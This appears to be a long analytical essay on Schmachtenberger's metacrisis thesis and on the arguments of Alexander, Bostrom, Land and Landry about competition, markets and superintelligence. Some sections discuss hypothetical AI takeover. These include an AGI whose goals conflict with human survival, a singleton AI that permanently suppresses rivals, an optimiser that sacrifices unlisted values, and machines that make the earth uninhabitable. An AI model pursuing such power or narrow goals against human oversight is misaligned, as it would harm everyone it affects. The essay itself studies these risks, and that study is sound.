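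Schmachtenberger's answer is to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a technology is safe whenever it might do irreversible, catastrophic harm. On The Great Simplification in 2024, he gave the example of leaded petrol, which American regulators restricted only after it had damaged the minds of millions of people. In an October 2022 episode, he had explained why developers rarely prove safety voluntarily. A company that studies the risks thoroughly loses the market to one that does not, and each developer tells itself that it must win because the others are less ethical.

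Hagens objected that if companies tested everything properly they would make almost no products. Schmachtenberger replied that they would make far fewer, and that the world would be better for it. His reply leaves out the harm that the missing products would have prevented, such as the deaths of people waiting for a vaccine. But caution and competition can coexist. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that new medicines are safe before selling them, and they still compete fiercely because the law applies to all of them.

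### The self-termination argument

Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct* gives the argument about rivalry in four short sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Rivalry causes harm.
2. Technology multiplies that harm, and its power grows exponentially.
3. The world can absorb only so much harm.
4. Nobody can put the technology away.
5. So either rivalry ends or civilization does.

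Let P be the power of technology, h the harm that rivals do per unit of power, and K the most harm the world can absorb. Civilization survives as long as hP is less than K. If h is constant and P grows at a steady rate, hP eventually passes K, however large K is. For example, if harm is now 1 per cent of the limit and power grows by 5 per cent a year, the world reaches the limit in about 94 years. A reform that halves h delays this by only 14 years, which helps to explain why Schmachtenberger has so little faith in partial reforms.

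If h also falls by 5 per cent a year, however, total harm shrinks slightly and the world never reaches the limit. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people cannot keep reducing harm per unit of power as fast as power grows.

Some harms have fallen while carmakers and power companies went on competing. Americans drove about two and a half times as many miles in 2023 as in 1972, but about a quarter fewer people died on their roads. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over. Schmachtenberger accepts that some progress is real, and told Hagens that nobody wants to go back to a world without painkillers. A later episode of The Great Simplification, from June 2024, was about whether what people call progress has been good for humanity and nature overall.

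A better reply is that a falling average is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because life could get safer every year until a nuclear war.

Not all rivalry does the kind of harm the argument requires. Schmachtenberger's definition includes any contest in which a win can come at someone else's expense, so it covers bakeries competing for customers. When a bakery closes, its owner loses, but such losses do not accumulate into a global catastrophe. The argument is much stronger for war and for pollution that nobody pays for. It would support ending or limiting those forms of rivalry, but he would need a further reason to reject all rivalry. He could say that harmless competition contributes to the dangerous kind, since bakeries add to national income, which pays for weapons.

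Deterrence is the clearest case of more power not leading to more harm. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though several rivals have had them for decades. In the earlier Future Thinkers interview, Schmachtenberger said that the superpowers can no longer win a war against each other. He meant this as evidence that win-lose games now end with everyone losing, but it also gives the superpowers a strong reason not to fight. He said deterrence worked because only large states could build the bomb, and they could watch one another. It will be harder to deter small groups once they can do comparable damage. He suggested to Rutt that a person with a biological weapon rigged to go off at their death would be beyond the reach of any law.

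Technology can also help the world withstand more harm. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Schmachtenberger would answer that attackers can use the same tools, as when AI that designs proteins to treat cancer also helps to design bioweapons. A defender has to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. But whether new technology favours attack or defence has to be settled field by field. Well-made encryption, for instance, costs almost nothing to use and can keep out even a powerful state.

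The premise that nobody can put technology away is more true of knowledge than of weapons. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. Both countries still know how to make these weapons, though nuclear weapons also require rare materials, a constraint that doesn't apply to software.

Much also depends on the word "eventually". If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, there is a 50 per cent chance of one within 69 years, and catastrophe is practically certain over a long enough time. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and then shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year, civilization has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving forever. So a risky period need not end in disaster if people keep making the world safer. By the same arithmetic, the cooperative civilization that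 Schmachtenberger wants would probably slide back into rivalry within a thousand years if it had even a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year.

### An asteroid, a plague and a lone developer

Schmachtenberger has given different answers about how many risks share these causes. He told Rutt that all catastrophic risks do, but his written summary restricts the claim to risks that humans create, and *Critical Factors* weakens it to "[Almost] all".

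An asteroid would strike the earth whether or not anyone was competing, and the defence against it is technology. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The United States gains enough from its own protection to pay for much of this work itself, so a multipolar trap over who pays is less likely, even though every country benefits. The best case for including asteroids comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it. That would make the defence a new danger between rivals, though competition would still not explain the natural threat from asteroids.

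A pandemic of natural origin partly fits the claim. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, when technology was advancing slowly. *Critical Factors* links modern pandemics to crowded cities, travel and ecological damage, all of which can help a virus spread or reach people. These links fit the account of open loops and fragile systems. Such conditions make a pandemic more likely or more severe, but a virus can jump from an animal to a person without any of them. Modern societies also have vaccines and hospitals that medieval Europe lacked.

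Leaving out natural hazards does little to weaken Schmachtenberger's claim. Humans have survived them for about 300,000 years, so the chance that one will wipe out humanity in any given century is probably very small. If so, most of the existential risk in the near future comes from human activity, and "almost all" is reasonable.

AI is a harder exception because it may be one of the largest risks. A single developer with no competitors and no deadline could still build a highly capable AI whose goals turn out to conflict with human survival. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, began his case for AI risk on Clearer Thinking by arguing that intelligence gave humans control over their environment. An AI more intelligent than people might take that control from them, and this argument applies even if only one company is building AI.

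Schmachtenberger acknowledges that extinction does not require a conflict. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined a single-celled organism from another planet that poisons life on Earth or uses up its resources simply by reproducing faster. In the earlier Future Thinkers interview, he described most of the AI scenarios in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as similar accidents. The idea of complicated systems does not fit these scenarios well either, because an AI that maintains and improves itself would no longer be a fragile machine that needs outside repair. His point about narrow solutions does fit, because the developer makes the AI capable without solving the harder problem of making it safe.

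Rivalry still matters, because a developer in a race may feel unable to spend even ten more weeks on safety, when without competitors it could spend ten more years. But a lone developer could be careless or overconfident. Even if there were no multipolar traps, people would still have to work out how to build such an AI safely.

### Does solving one problem at a time have to fail?

Schmachtenberger said on Future Thinkers that anyone who tackles ocean dead zones, plastic or species extinction as "one offs" will certainly fail and will delay collapse by a year at most. *Critical Factors*, by contrast, allows that radical investment might slow the risks one by one.

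One of his reasons, which he gave on The Great Simplification in January 2022, is that solving a problem can move the harm elsewhere. *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, by NonZeroSumJames, repeats his example of a region that stops elephant poaching, only for the poachers to turn to other species even closer to extinction. His other reason is that new dangers keep arising from the same source.

The value of removing one danger depends on how large it is relative to the others. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilization in a given year. Civilization would then last about 100 years on average, and removing one danger would add only about 11. If instead one danger accounted for nine tenths of the same total risk, removing it would extend the average to about 1,000 years. New dangers might cut this short, but people would have had more time to prepare for them.

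A shared cause also doesn't have to be the best place to intervene. All fires need oxygen, but fire brigades protect against them by installing alarms and keeping fuel away from flames, which is much easier than removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Rivalry may be similar, since states have found it easier to ban particular weapons than to stop being rivals.

Rutt, playing the sceptic, proposed a middle course between a single fix and a new civilization. Governments would get money out of politics and set a few powerful rules for the market. One was a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises to $200 over 15 years, with a matching tariff on goods from countries that refuse to impose it. Schmachtenberger called this general approach "formally impossible". He argued that companies hurt by a law would pay to have it repealed. He also argued that Brazil or Russia might keep buying cheap Chinese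 goods, and that voters in the countries with the tariff would see their countries falling behind and demand its removal.

These obstacles are serious, but they do not prove impossibility. The European Union began to charge for the carbon in some imports in January 2026, under a scheme much like Rutt's tariff. Turkey, which sells heavily to Europe, had passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. It is too early to say how long the scheme will last, but at least one trading partner has moved towards the stricter rules.

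Schmachtenberger groups the campaign against cigarettes with the phase-out of CFCs. He sees both as victories over a single industry, which are little evidence of what can be done about energy. But some dangers on his list do not involve the whole economy as energy does. For example, few industries need to handle the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

### Objections from effective altruists

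Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have debated the metacrisis online. One critic accepted that technology makes humanity more powerful and that the world is becoming more interconnected, but not that human culture is too immature to handle this power. The critic argued that the whole case rests on this last premise, which its supporters mostly assume. The premise also groups together values, symbols, institutions and habits of thought, which are unlikely to matter equally. And states have often managed to coordinate when the stakes were high, as they did over CFCs and chemical weapons. If so, it may be sensible to strengthen the institutions that made this possible.

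One of Schmachtenberger's two defences is the record of earlier civilizations, such as Rome and the Maya, which he says brought about their own collapse. The critic replied that this evidence undercuts the emphasis on culture, because if very different cultures all collapsed, a change of culture may not prevent the next collapse. Schmachtenberger can answer that these civilizations had rivalry and overuse of the land in common. But some of them also fell partly to outside enemies, and many of their people lived on under new rulers, so the record is weak evidence that every civilization destroys itself.

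His other defence is that maturity is relative to power. Institutions that could phase out a refrigerant over several decades may be too slow for a technology that spreads in months. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Humanity survived taking almost a century to correct that mistake, but it might not survive being as slow with an engineered virus. This is a better argument than the one from fallen empires, because it does not require past institutions to have failed.

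Another participant worried that the metacrisis framing treats all threats as roughly equal when some, above all AI, now look much more urgent. Cultural change usually takes decades, but advanced AI may leave only a few years. *Critical Factors* does rank the dangers to some extent, but it puts disinformation closest to the point of no return. Schmachtenberger could reply that concentrating on AI still means dealing with rivalry, since competition is a large part of why companies and states rush to build it. That would be a strong reason to slow the AI race, but it would not show that slowing it has to wait until rivalry ends everywhere else.

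## The market as an intelligence with the wrong goals

In his May 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger argued that people have already created something like a superintelligence out of companies, states and markets. He sees AI as speeding up that system, not just as one more danger that competition makes worse.

He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition a termite colony is intelligent, even though no single termite understands what the colony is doing. Markets coordinate people in a similar way. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how prices make this possible. If a source of tin runs out, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without hearing why.

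Hagens asked whether anyone had invented capitalism. Schmachtenberger said that people took some of the steps consciously, but nobody chose the overall direction. He said Smith's invisible hand would be a good god if buyers wanted only things that improved their lives and chose rationally among them, because sellers would then compete to improve people's lives. He thinks this has become less and less true. Companies have learned to create demand for things that do people no good, and prices leave out environmental damage. "Moloch" is a name for what the same mechanism produces under those conditions.

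Near the end, he called the combined intelligence of companies, states and the world "already a general autonomous superintelligence". He said it runs on human minds as well as computer chips and serves all their narrow goals together. But a few minutes later, he said they had not finished answering whether the market is a superintelligence.

A later post, *Aligned Economic Systems* (Owocki and Schmachtenberger, 2026), makes a stronger claim. It describes the global financial system as a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human wellbeing, and says this is not a metaphor. Schmachtenberger may not have co-written it, since another version with the same title and date credits only Owocki (2026).

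The comparison can also be used to reassure people. The online essay *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* measures intelligence by the output of goods and services, and finds markets far more intelligent than unorganised people. Calling the market a superintelligence therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should fear it, which depends on whether it has goals and what they are.

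### Hagens's superorganism

In *Economics for the Future*, Hagens (2019) compared the world economy to a flock of starlings. Each bird copies its neighbours, avoids getting too close and flies towards the centre, and together they form shapes that no bird planned. People also follow simple rules. They work together to earn a surplus, pursue what their culture approves of and spend the surplus on comfort and fun. The result is a "superorganism", a world economy organised around profit and growth that needs materials and technology and consumes energy at a rate of 17 trillion watts.

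Hagens adds that banks create money when they lend it, but not the interest that borrowers owe, so the economy has to keep growing. Many economists reject this reasoning, because banks and their shareholders can spend the interest they receive, which allows borrowers to earn it back. Hagens has stronger evidence that world energy use and output have risen together since 1965. He attributes falling emissions in rich countries to factories moving abroad, but that explains only part of the fall. Britain's emissions have dropped since 2007 even counting the goods it imports.

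The two men describe the whole differently. Hagens called the superorganism mindless and compared it to an amoeba. He wrote that a superorganism could in principle be superintelligent, but that this one is not and cannot plan. Yet he also said it has survival instincts that override the people in it.

They also differ over growth. Hagens treats it as the goal, but Schmachtenberger told him it is a by-product. Each party wants a little more wealth or security for itself, its rivals then feel less secure and try to catch up, and the total grows although nobody was aiming at it. That is too strong for national economies, since governments do aim at growth and China announces a target every year, but no one sets a target for the world economy.

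### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger argues that AI will serve the goals of whoever builds it. An army wants security, and a listed company has to seek profit. The company's directors owe a duty to its shareholders, and limited liability protects those shareholders from paying for most of the harm the company does. A company therefore has reason to build AI that raises profits even when it does great harm to other people.

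He also thinks that AI combines with other technologies more readily than anything before it. AI can help design drugs, weapons, advertisements and better computer chips, whereas a nuclear weapon does not help anyone design a drug. This is why he called AI an accelerant of every risk in the metacrisis.

In a 2024 follow-up on The Great Simplification, he applied this to the environment. Data centres use electricity, water and metals, but he expects AI to do more damage by helping companies find and extract oil and minerals, and by increasing spending generally. He is probably right to look beyond data centres, which used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, though their share is rising.

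Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $100 and costs $105 to extract, so nobody mines it. AI cuts the cost by a tenth, to $94.50, and a mine opens. If the mine does $30 of damage to its neighbours for every tonne, the owner gains $5.50 and everyone together, including the owner, loses $24.50. If the owner had to pay for the damage, the full cost would be $124.50 and the mine would stay closed. The owner would then have a reason to use AI to reduce the damage. In this example, AI makes things worse only because the owner doesn't pay for the damage.

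To support the acceleration argument, Hagens said that people have become 36 per cent more efficient in their use of energy since 1990, yet use 63 per cent more of it. He takes this as an example of the Jevons paradox. But the world's population grew by about half in that time, so energy use per person rose by only about 8 per cent. Efficiency alone was not enough to prevent the increase in total use, though the figures do not show that it caused the increase.

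Hagens (2026) returned to the subject in *A Country of Geniuses*, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens describes this as the superorganism building its own cognitive layer. Amodei had imagined economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years. Hagens doubts that this is physically possible. He thinks people should worry less about whether AI models have the right goals and more about whether courts, regulators and company boards do.

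### General AI inside capitalism

In 2023 Schmachtenberger treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a danger separate from the acceleration. He contrasted it with a chess program that was given only the rules and the definition of a win, and became better than any human within hours of playing against itself. An AGI could enter a field it had never trained in and work out for itself what to aim at. It would probably seek more energy and money, since both help with almost any goal. People do not hate the animals in factory farms, but they pursue aims that leave out the animals' interests. An AGI with narrow goals might treat people the same way.

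Better goals are hard to write down. GDP can rise because of war and addiction. Developers could add measures of inequality and carbon emissions, but he argued that any list leaves something out, and that a powerful enough optimiser will sacrifice whatever it omits. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that treats AI alignment as a special case of a problem with capitalism, makes a similar point about ethics. None of the leading ethical theories seems to capture all of people's moral intuitions, so developers may not be able to specify everything an AI should care about.

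Schmachtenberger uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to notice what the list leaves out. He concluded that only a group whose own goal was the thriving of all life in perpetuity could safely build AGI. Companies and rival states have narrower goals, so he thinks nobody can safely build it under capitalism or while states compete.

He said only that a group with the right goal could "possibly" succeed. That caution is justified, because even a well-meaning developer without rivals could build an AGI with the wrong goals. Likewise, a greedy company will not necessarily build a greedy AGI, though it may skimp on safety.

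A narrow goal does not always lead to an unsafe product. Airlines seek profit, but their planes very rarely crash, because crashes are expensive for them and regulators ground unsafe planes. The comparison is weaker for AGI, because aviation became safe partly as people learned from crashes, and the first serious failure of an AGI might leave no chance to learn from it.

### Does a market have a goal?

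The developers of the chess program defined what counts as winning. A market has rules too, but nobody has defined winning for the market as a whole. In his version of the Gitcoin post, Owocki says the economy optimises for GDP growth, shareholder returns and short-term profit. These can conflict. For example, a monopoly may earn more by raising its price and producing less, which is good for its shareholders but bad for GDP.

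A crowd of rational people may not act like one rational person. Suppose Anna and Ben each have 12 coins to spend every day. Anna always buys six loaves of bread and spends the rest on wine. Ben always buys six bottles of wine and spends the rest on bread.

| | Monday: bread costs 1, wine costs 2 | Tuesday: bread costs 2, wine costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 loaves, 3 bottles | 6 loaves, 0 bottles |
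| Ben | 0 loaves, 6 bottles | 3 loaves, 6 bottles |
| Together | 6 loaves, 9 bottles | 9 loaves, 6 bottles |

Each of them is consistent, but together they buy more wine on the day it is more expensive. They spend 24 coins each day, although the other day's basket would have cost only 21. A single shopper who did this would prefer each basket to the other.

The economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result in the early 1970s. In an economy with at least as many people as goods, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if everyone is rational. Total demand must change without jumps, people must pay for what they buy with what they sell, and doubling every price must leave demand unchanged, but individual rationality puts few other limits on the total.

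The theorem shows that a market can lack consistent preferences even when everyone in it has them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If everyone divided their spending between goods in the same proportions, for example, total demand would look like one person's.

Schmachtenberger has a better case for production. If companies take prices as given and do not affect one another's output, each company's pursuit of profit leads to the same production that a single owner of them all would choose at those prices. This fails in a multipolar trap. Competing boats that empty a sea earn less than they would under one owner of the whole fleet, who would leave enough fish to breed. The cases that worry Schmachtenberger most are therefore those in which a market behaves least like a single profit-seeker.

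He could reply that he spoke of many narrow goals, not one. That describes an economy reasonably well, but it makes the term "misaligned superintelligence" misleading, because correcting the economy would mean changing the incentives of many people and companies rather than a single goal.

The warning about AI does not depend on comparing the market to an intelligence. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook argues that markets are leading humanity towards an uncontrollable superintelligence because they handle its particular risks poorly. This argument requires only that companies gain from building AI while other people bear much of the risk.

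### Agent or equilibrium

An agent and an equilibrium can look alike as long as nothing changes. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, but if someone tilts the bowl, it settles in a new place. A child who wanted the marble in the old place would put it back. To find out whether a market is more like the marble or the child, one can change the rules and see whether the old outcome returns.

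Governments can often redirect a market while its firms go on seeking profit. In 1990 the United States capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and made their owners hold a permit for every ton. The owners then pursued profit by buying cleaner coal and fitting filters. Buyers can also redirect a market without a ban. In 2009 governments and a charity promised $1.5 billion for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, and drug companies supplied them.

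Other cases look more like the work of an agent. When American manufacturers stopped using PFOA, a toxic chemical in non-stick coatings, some replaced it with a close relative that turned out to be toxic too. Australia began charging companies for carbon emissions in 2012 and repealed the law two years later. Schmachtenberger had warned Rutt to expect such repeals. In 2024 he concluded that a reformer should ask which side has more lasting force behind it, rather than whether a law has passed.

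But particular companies looked for the cheapest legal substitute, and particular politicians and businesses campaigned against the carbon charge. They have plans and budgets, and they do not all want the same thing. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support restricting them once it expected to sell the substitutes. Reformers can look for such allies, which would make little sense if the market were a single opponent.

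The 2020 pandemic tested the survival instincts that Hagens attributes to the superorganism. Within weeks, governments closed large parts of their economies to save lives, and world output fell by about 3 per cent that year. Governments also spent trillions to keep businesses from failing, as Hagens might have predicted. But people had shown they could put another goal ahead of growth, at least for a while.

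This independence may not last. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* pointed out that capitalism has so far consisted of humans. If AI systems did most of the work, companies might have no reason to pay people enough to live on. Researchers study this concern under the name "gradual disempowerment".

### Nick Land's version

Nick Land, a British philosopher who later became a prominent neoreactionary writer, described capital as an intelligence long before Schmachtenberger did. His 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" portrays the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land's accelerationism holds that capital and technology drive each other forward, and he does not want people to bring them under control.

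In 2024, Schmachtenberger named Land and Nick Bostrom among the philosophers that all of Silicon Valley follows. That is an exaggeration, and the pairing is odd because Bostrom is famous for warning that AI could escape human control.

Land and Schmachtenberger describe the process in much the same way. Both see it as something that reinforces itself and that nobody designed, with AI as its next stage, and both think that means have turned into ends. Schmachtenberger described the heart of Moloch as people using power to gain more power, and said that empires did this long before modern markets existed. Land has argued that the drive to become more capable is the only goal an intelligence needs.

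Schmachtenberger and Land disagree about some facts. Schmachtenberger thinks wisdom can restrain intelligence and direct it to other ends, whereas Land thinks a growing intelligence will not keep pursuing goals set from outside. Schmachtenberger also believes people can stop the race. He told Hagens that whoever leads an arms race has the power to propose a real agreement, and that leaders call one impossible because they hope to win. The sulphur and CFC cases count in his favour, although neither involved a technology that could act on its own. They also suggest that he would do better to describe markets as equilibria, which people can shift by changing the rules, than as a superintelligence, which might resist.

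Evidence about markets could not fully settle the disagreement between Schmachtenberger and Land. Even if they agreed on all the facts and expected capital and AI to leave humanity behind, Schmachtenberger would call that a catastrophe, because he values the thriving of all life, and Land would see no fault to correct.

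## Why not let a superintelligence do the coordinating?

Alexander, like Land, expected unchecked competition to leave human values behind, but he wanted to prevent that. Land doubts that people can fix an intelligence's goals. Alexander agreed with Bostrom that an intelligence of any strength can have almost any goal, so people could in principle build one that cares about art, science and love. This intelligence, which he called a gardener, would watch over the whole universe and permanently end the competition.

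The gardener has to cover everything because a smaller garden would face competition from outside. Suppose one country bans dangerous research, restrains its markets and looks after its people, while its rivals do none of this. Alexander thought the country would lose to its rivals, have to copy them, or have to spend more and more on its defences.

He thought a gardener was within reach because an AI that can design a better AI starts a feedback loop. If the loop runs fast enough, one system could get far enough ahead to suppress every competitor permanently. He expected disaster if several systems reached that point together. His hope therefore depended on one system winning clearly and sharing human values. Otherwise he foresaw either a superintelligence that turns the world into something worthless, such as paper clips, or a contest among digital minds that gradually eliminates everything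 except competitiveness.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* agrees that bad incentives cause many of the world's problems, but argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he treats people as wholly selfish. A little concern for others can make a large difference. In the example of the ten tribes, a tribe that cuts gains 2 units, while each of the other nine loses 1. It would stop cutting if it cared about their losses even a quarter as much as its own. But concern for others helps less where ruthless groups conquer kind ones, as in the parable of the plough.

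### The case for a single power

Alexander wanted a kind of singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful AI would each be a singleton, and any of them could solve global coordination problems.

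A multipolar trap among states seems to call for a superintelligence because nobody else can reliably punish a state that cheats. A singleton has no rival of equal power, and if it can also detect all cheating, small penalties are enough to deter states.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) made the case more urgent. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over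 a decade.

This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone wants to forbid. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, and while many people act in their own interest, a few would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them.

Some of Bostrom's black balls create multipolar traps. In "safe first strike", whichever state attacks first survives, so each is afraid to wait. In "worse global warming", a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. Other black balls do not create traps. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few people would use one even though hardly anyone would gain by it. A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the planet would not be a trap either,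 because the scientists would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly.

Bostrom calls the solution to "safe first strike" trivial once the world has effective global governance, since the governing institution can forbid the attack and send inspectors. Stopping lone attackers takes policing, for which he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. It would cost $140 per person per year, or about 1 per cent of world output.

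Bostrom doesn't recommend building a surveillance system now. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about the hypothesis, complained that critics often misread him on this point. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He argues that the more likely it is, the stronger the reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that people must weigh this against the dangers of both. But he doubts the world can wait for a clear warning, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

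### Two attractors and a third

Schmachtenberger accepts much of this diagnosis but fears the remedy. His talk for Rebel Wisdom, *In Search of the Third Attractor* (2022), described two likely futures as attractors, states that a system tends to move towards and stay in. One is chaotic breakdown, and the other is oppressive control that authorities would impose to prevent the breakdown.

On The Great Simplification in 2023 he put this as a dilemma. If separate groups hold power, multipolar traps drive them towards catastrophe. If one group holds all of it, the traps end, but nothing checks that group, and anyone who captures or corrupts it controls everything. He applied this to the hope that AI could replace the market, track every externality and plan the economy, and argued that such a central AI would itself be a dystopia.

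As a rough model, let C be the least control that prevents catastrophe, and D the most control that a society can bear without becoming a tyranny. The dilemma assumes that C is greater than D, so that every level of control is either too weak or too strong. If C is less than D, the range between them is safe. C depends on the technology. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons by watching reactors and enrichment plants, but to prevent "easy nukes" they would have to watch every home. D depends on institutions, because people can safely give more power to a body that they can correct or remove.

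The third attractor is Schmachtenberger's name for a future in the safe range. It must coordinate the world well enough to prevent global catastrophes, with checks and balances so that nobody can seize control. It must also be stable, or it would not be an attractor, though these requirements leave open whether anyone could build it in time. It can be neither a central AI nor a market that leaves out environmental costs. He expects it to use AI as democracy used the printing press, to help large numbers of people think and decide together. He said people are wiser in small groups, where they know one another well, and asked whether AI could bring some of that wisdom to larger groups.

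Schmachtenberger and Bostrom are closer here than their vocabulary suggests. Bostrom counts a moral code as a possible singleton, even without a ruler, if its followers give one another preferential treatment, so that joining becomes advantageous once enough others have joined. A third attractor that worked in a similar way might be a singleton in his broad sense.

Having no ruler does not guarantee freedom, though. Alexander imagined a country where everyone must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the system but upholds it out of fear of the others. So the third attractor needs to protect people from oppression by their neighbours as well as by governments.

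### Who would build the gardener?

Schmachtenberger begins his objection to a coordinating superintelligence by arguing that if competing companies and states build AI to serve their own narrow goals, the first superintelligence will be one competitor's weapon or product.

On The Great Simplification, he cited the history of two companies. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, partly because they worried about DeepMind's lead. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to focus on safety and took $300 million from Google. Both companies ended up in the AI race. He was wrong to call OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, but the error does not affect his point.

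A company in a race could still give its AI broad values, if only because customers in many countries would trust it more. The race does more harm by leaving developers less time to find out what their AI will do. This makes Alexander's plan circular, since people who need the gardener because they cannot coordinate would have to coordinate to build it carefully.

There may be a way out of this circle, because a handful of developers might manage to slow down once, even if two hundred states cannot solve every problem permanently. Doing so would free the developers from one of the hardest traps without a superintelligence to coordinate them. Schmachtenberger also hoped for an agreement to slow down, although he told Hagens that the prospects did not look good.

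### What a stated goal leaves out

Even a builder with no rivals would face the problem Schmachtenberger raised about GDP. A powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever its measures leave out. Suppose a community has 12 units of effort to divide between food, medicine and friendship. People need all three, so their wellbeing is the three amounts multiplied together. The community asks an AI to maximise food times medicine and forgets to mention friendship.

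| Food | Medicine | Friendship | The AI's score | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The AI's score rises at every step, while wellbeing doubles and then falls to zero. An AI that could move only 4 units of effort would look like a complete success, so people might trust a stronger one.

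Stuart Armstrong, in *Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, pointed out that optimisation need not sacrifice everything people value. He distinguished between goals joined by "and" and goals joined by "or". A politician who needs the votes of farmers and city-dwellers cannot abandon either group, while one who needs only farmers or city-dwellers may ignore one of them. In the example, a rule that no amount may fall below 3 would stop the AI at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which gives a wellbeing of almost 61. But somebody has to know that friendship belongs on the list, and Schmachtenberger worries about the things nobody has thought of.

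He concludes that wisdom must bind intelligence. Wisdom involves noticing what the list leaves out, and it often calls for restraint. On The Great Simplification, he traced this idea to the physicist David Bohm and to McGilchrist. Bohm blamed humanity's problems on a habit of perceiving separate parts instead of wholes. This habit lets people benefit one part at the expense of another, because they either do not care or do not notice.

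In *The Master and His Emissary*, McGilchrist describes two human capacities. The master perceives the whole without words or models, while the emissary picks out whatever is useful for a goal. McGilchrist argues that the emissary should serve the master but has taken over. Schmachtenberger sees AI as the emissary's kind of intelligence with vastly more power.

This describes well how clever people go wrong, but it gives little guidance for building something wise. If wisdom is defined as whatever the measures miss, nobody can use measures to check whether a person, a council or a machine has it. Machines might still have it, though. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI that stays uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Such an AI would treat its list of what people want as incomplete, which is much of what Schmachtenberger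 means by wisdom. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system much more capable than its makers would behave this way.

### One basket

Even if the builders have good intentions and a good method, they would be staking everything on one system. Bostrom made this objection himself. When a single state goes bad, its people can leave, other states can overtake or invade it, and happier countries can inspire its reformers. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to last forever.

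Alexander had discussed a similar argument for monarchy. In theory, a monarch has already won every competition and so can rule without distorted incentives. Readers objected that real monarchs never stop competing, because generals and officials can replace them. An AI that needed no generals or officials would escape this pressure, but it would also escape one of the last checks on a tyrant, the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire.

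The strength of the objection depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose a divided world has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, while a singleton has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny and is otherwise safe. The divided world's cumulative risk passes 20 per cent after 23 years and reaches 63 per cent after a century, so over a long period the singleton looks better.

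But nobody knows these numbers, and one choice is harder to reverse than the other. A divided world that survives another decade can still create a singleton, perhaps with better knowledge of how to do it, while a world under a bad singleton cannot go back. This is a reason to wait, though a weaker one if the yearly risk is large.

### Landry's argument

Forrest Landry has an objection that would apply even if developers gave the AI perfect goals. He and the AI safety researcher Remmelt Ellen call it "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the physical material of a living thing or a machine. Landry explained it in March 2023 on The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. With some steps filled in, it runs as follows:

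1. A self-sufficient AI has parts that wear out, so it must keep repairing, replacing and redesigning them.
2. The parts vary, and those that happen to last and spread become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.
3. Machines do best in conditions that differ from those people need. Chip-making, for example, involves extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
4. No system of control can find and correct all such changes for ever.
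5. So the machines will eventually make the earth uninhabitable for people and other living things.

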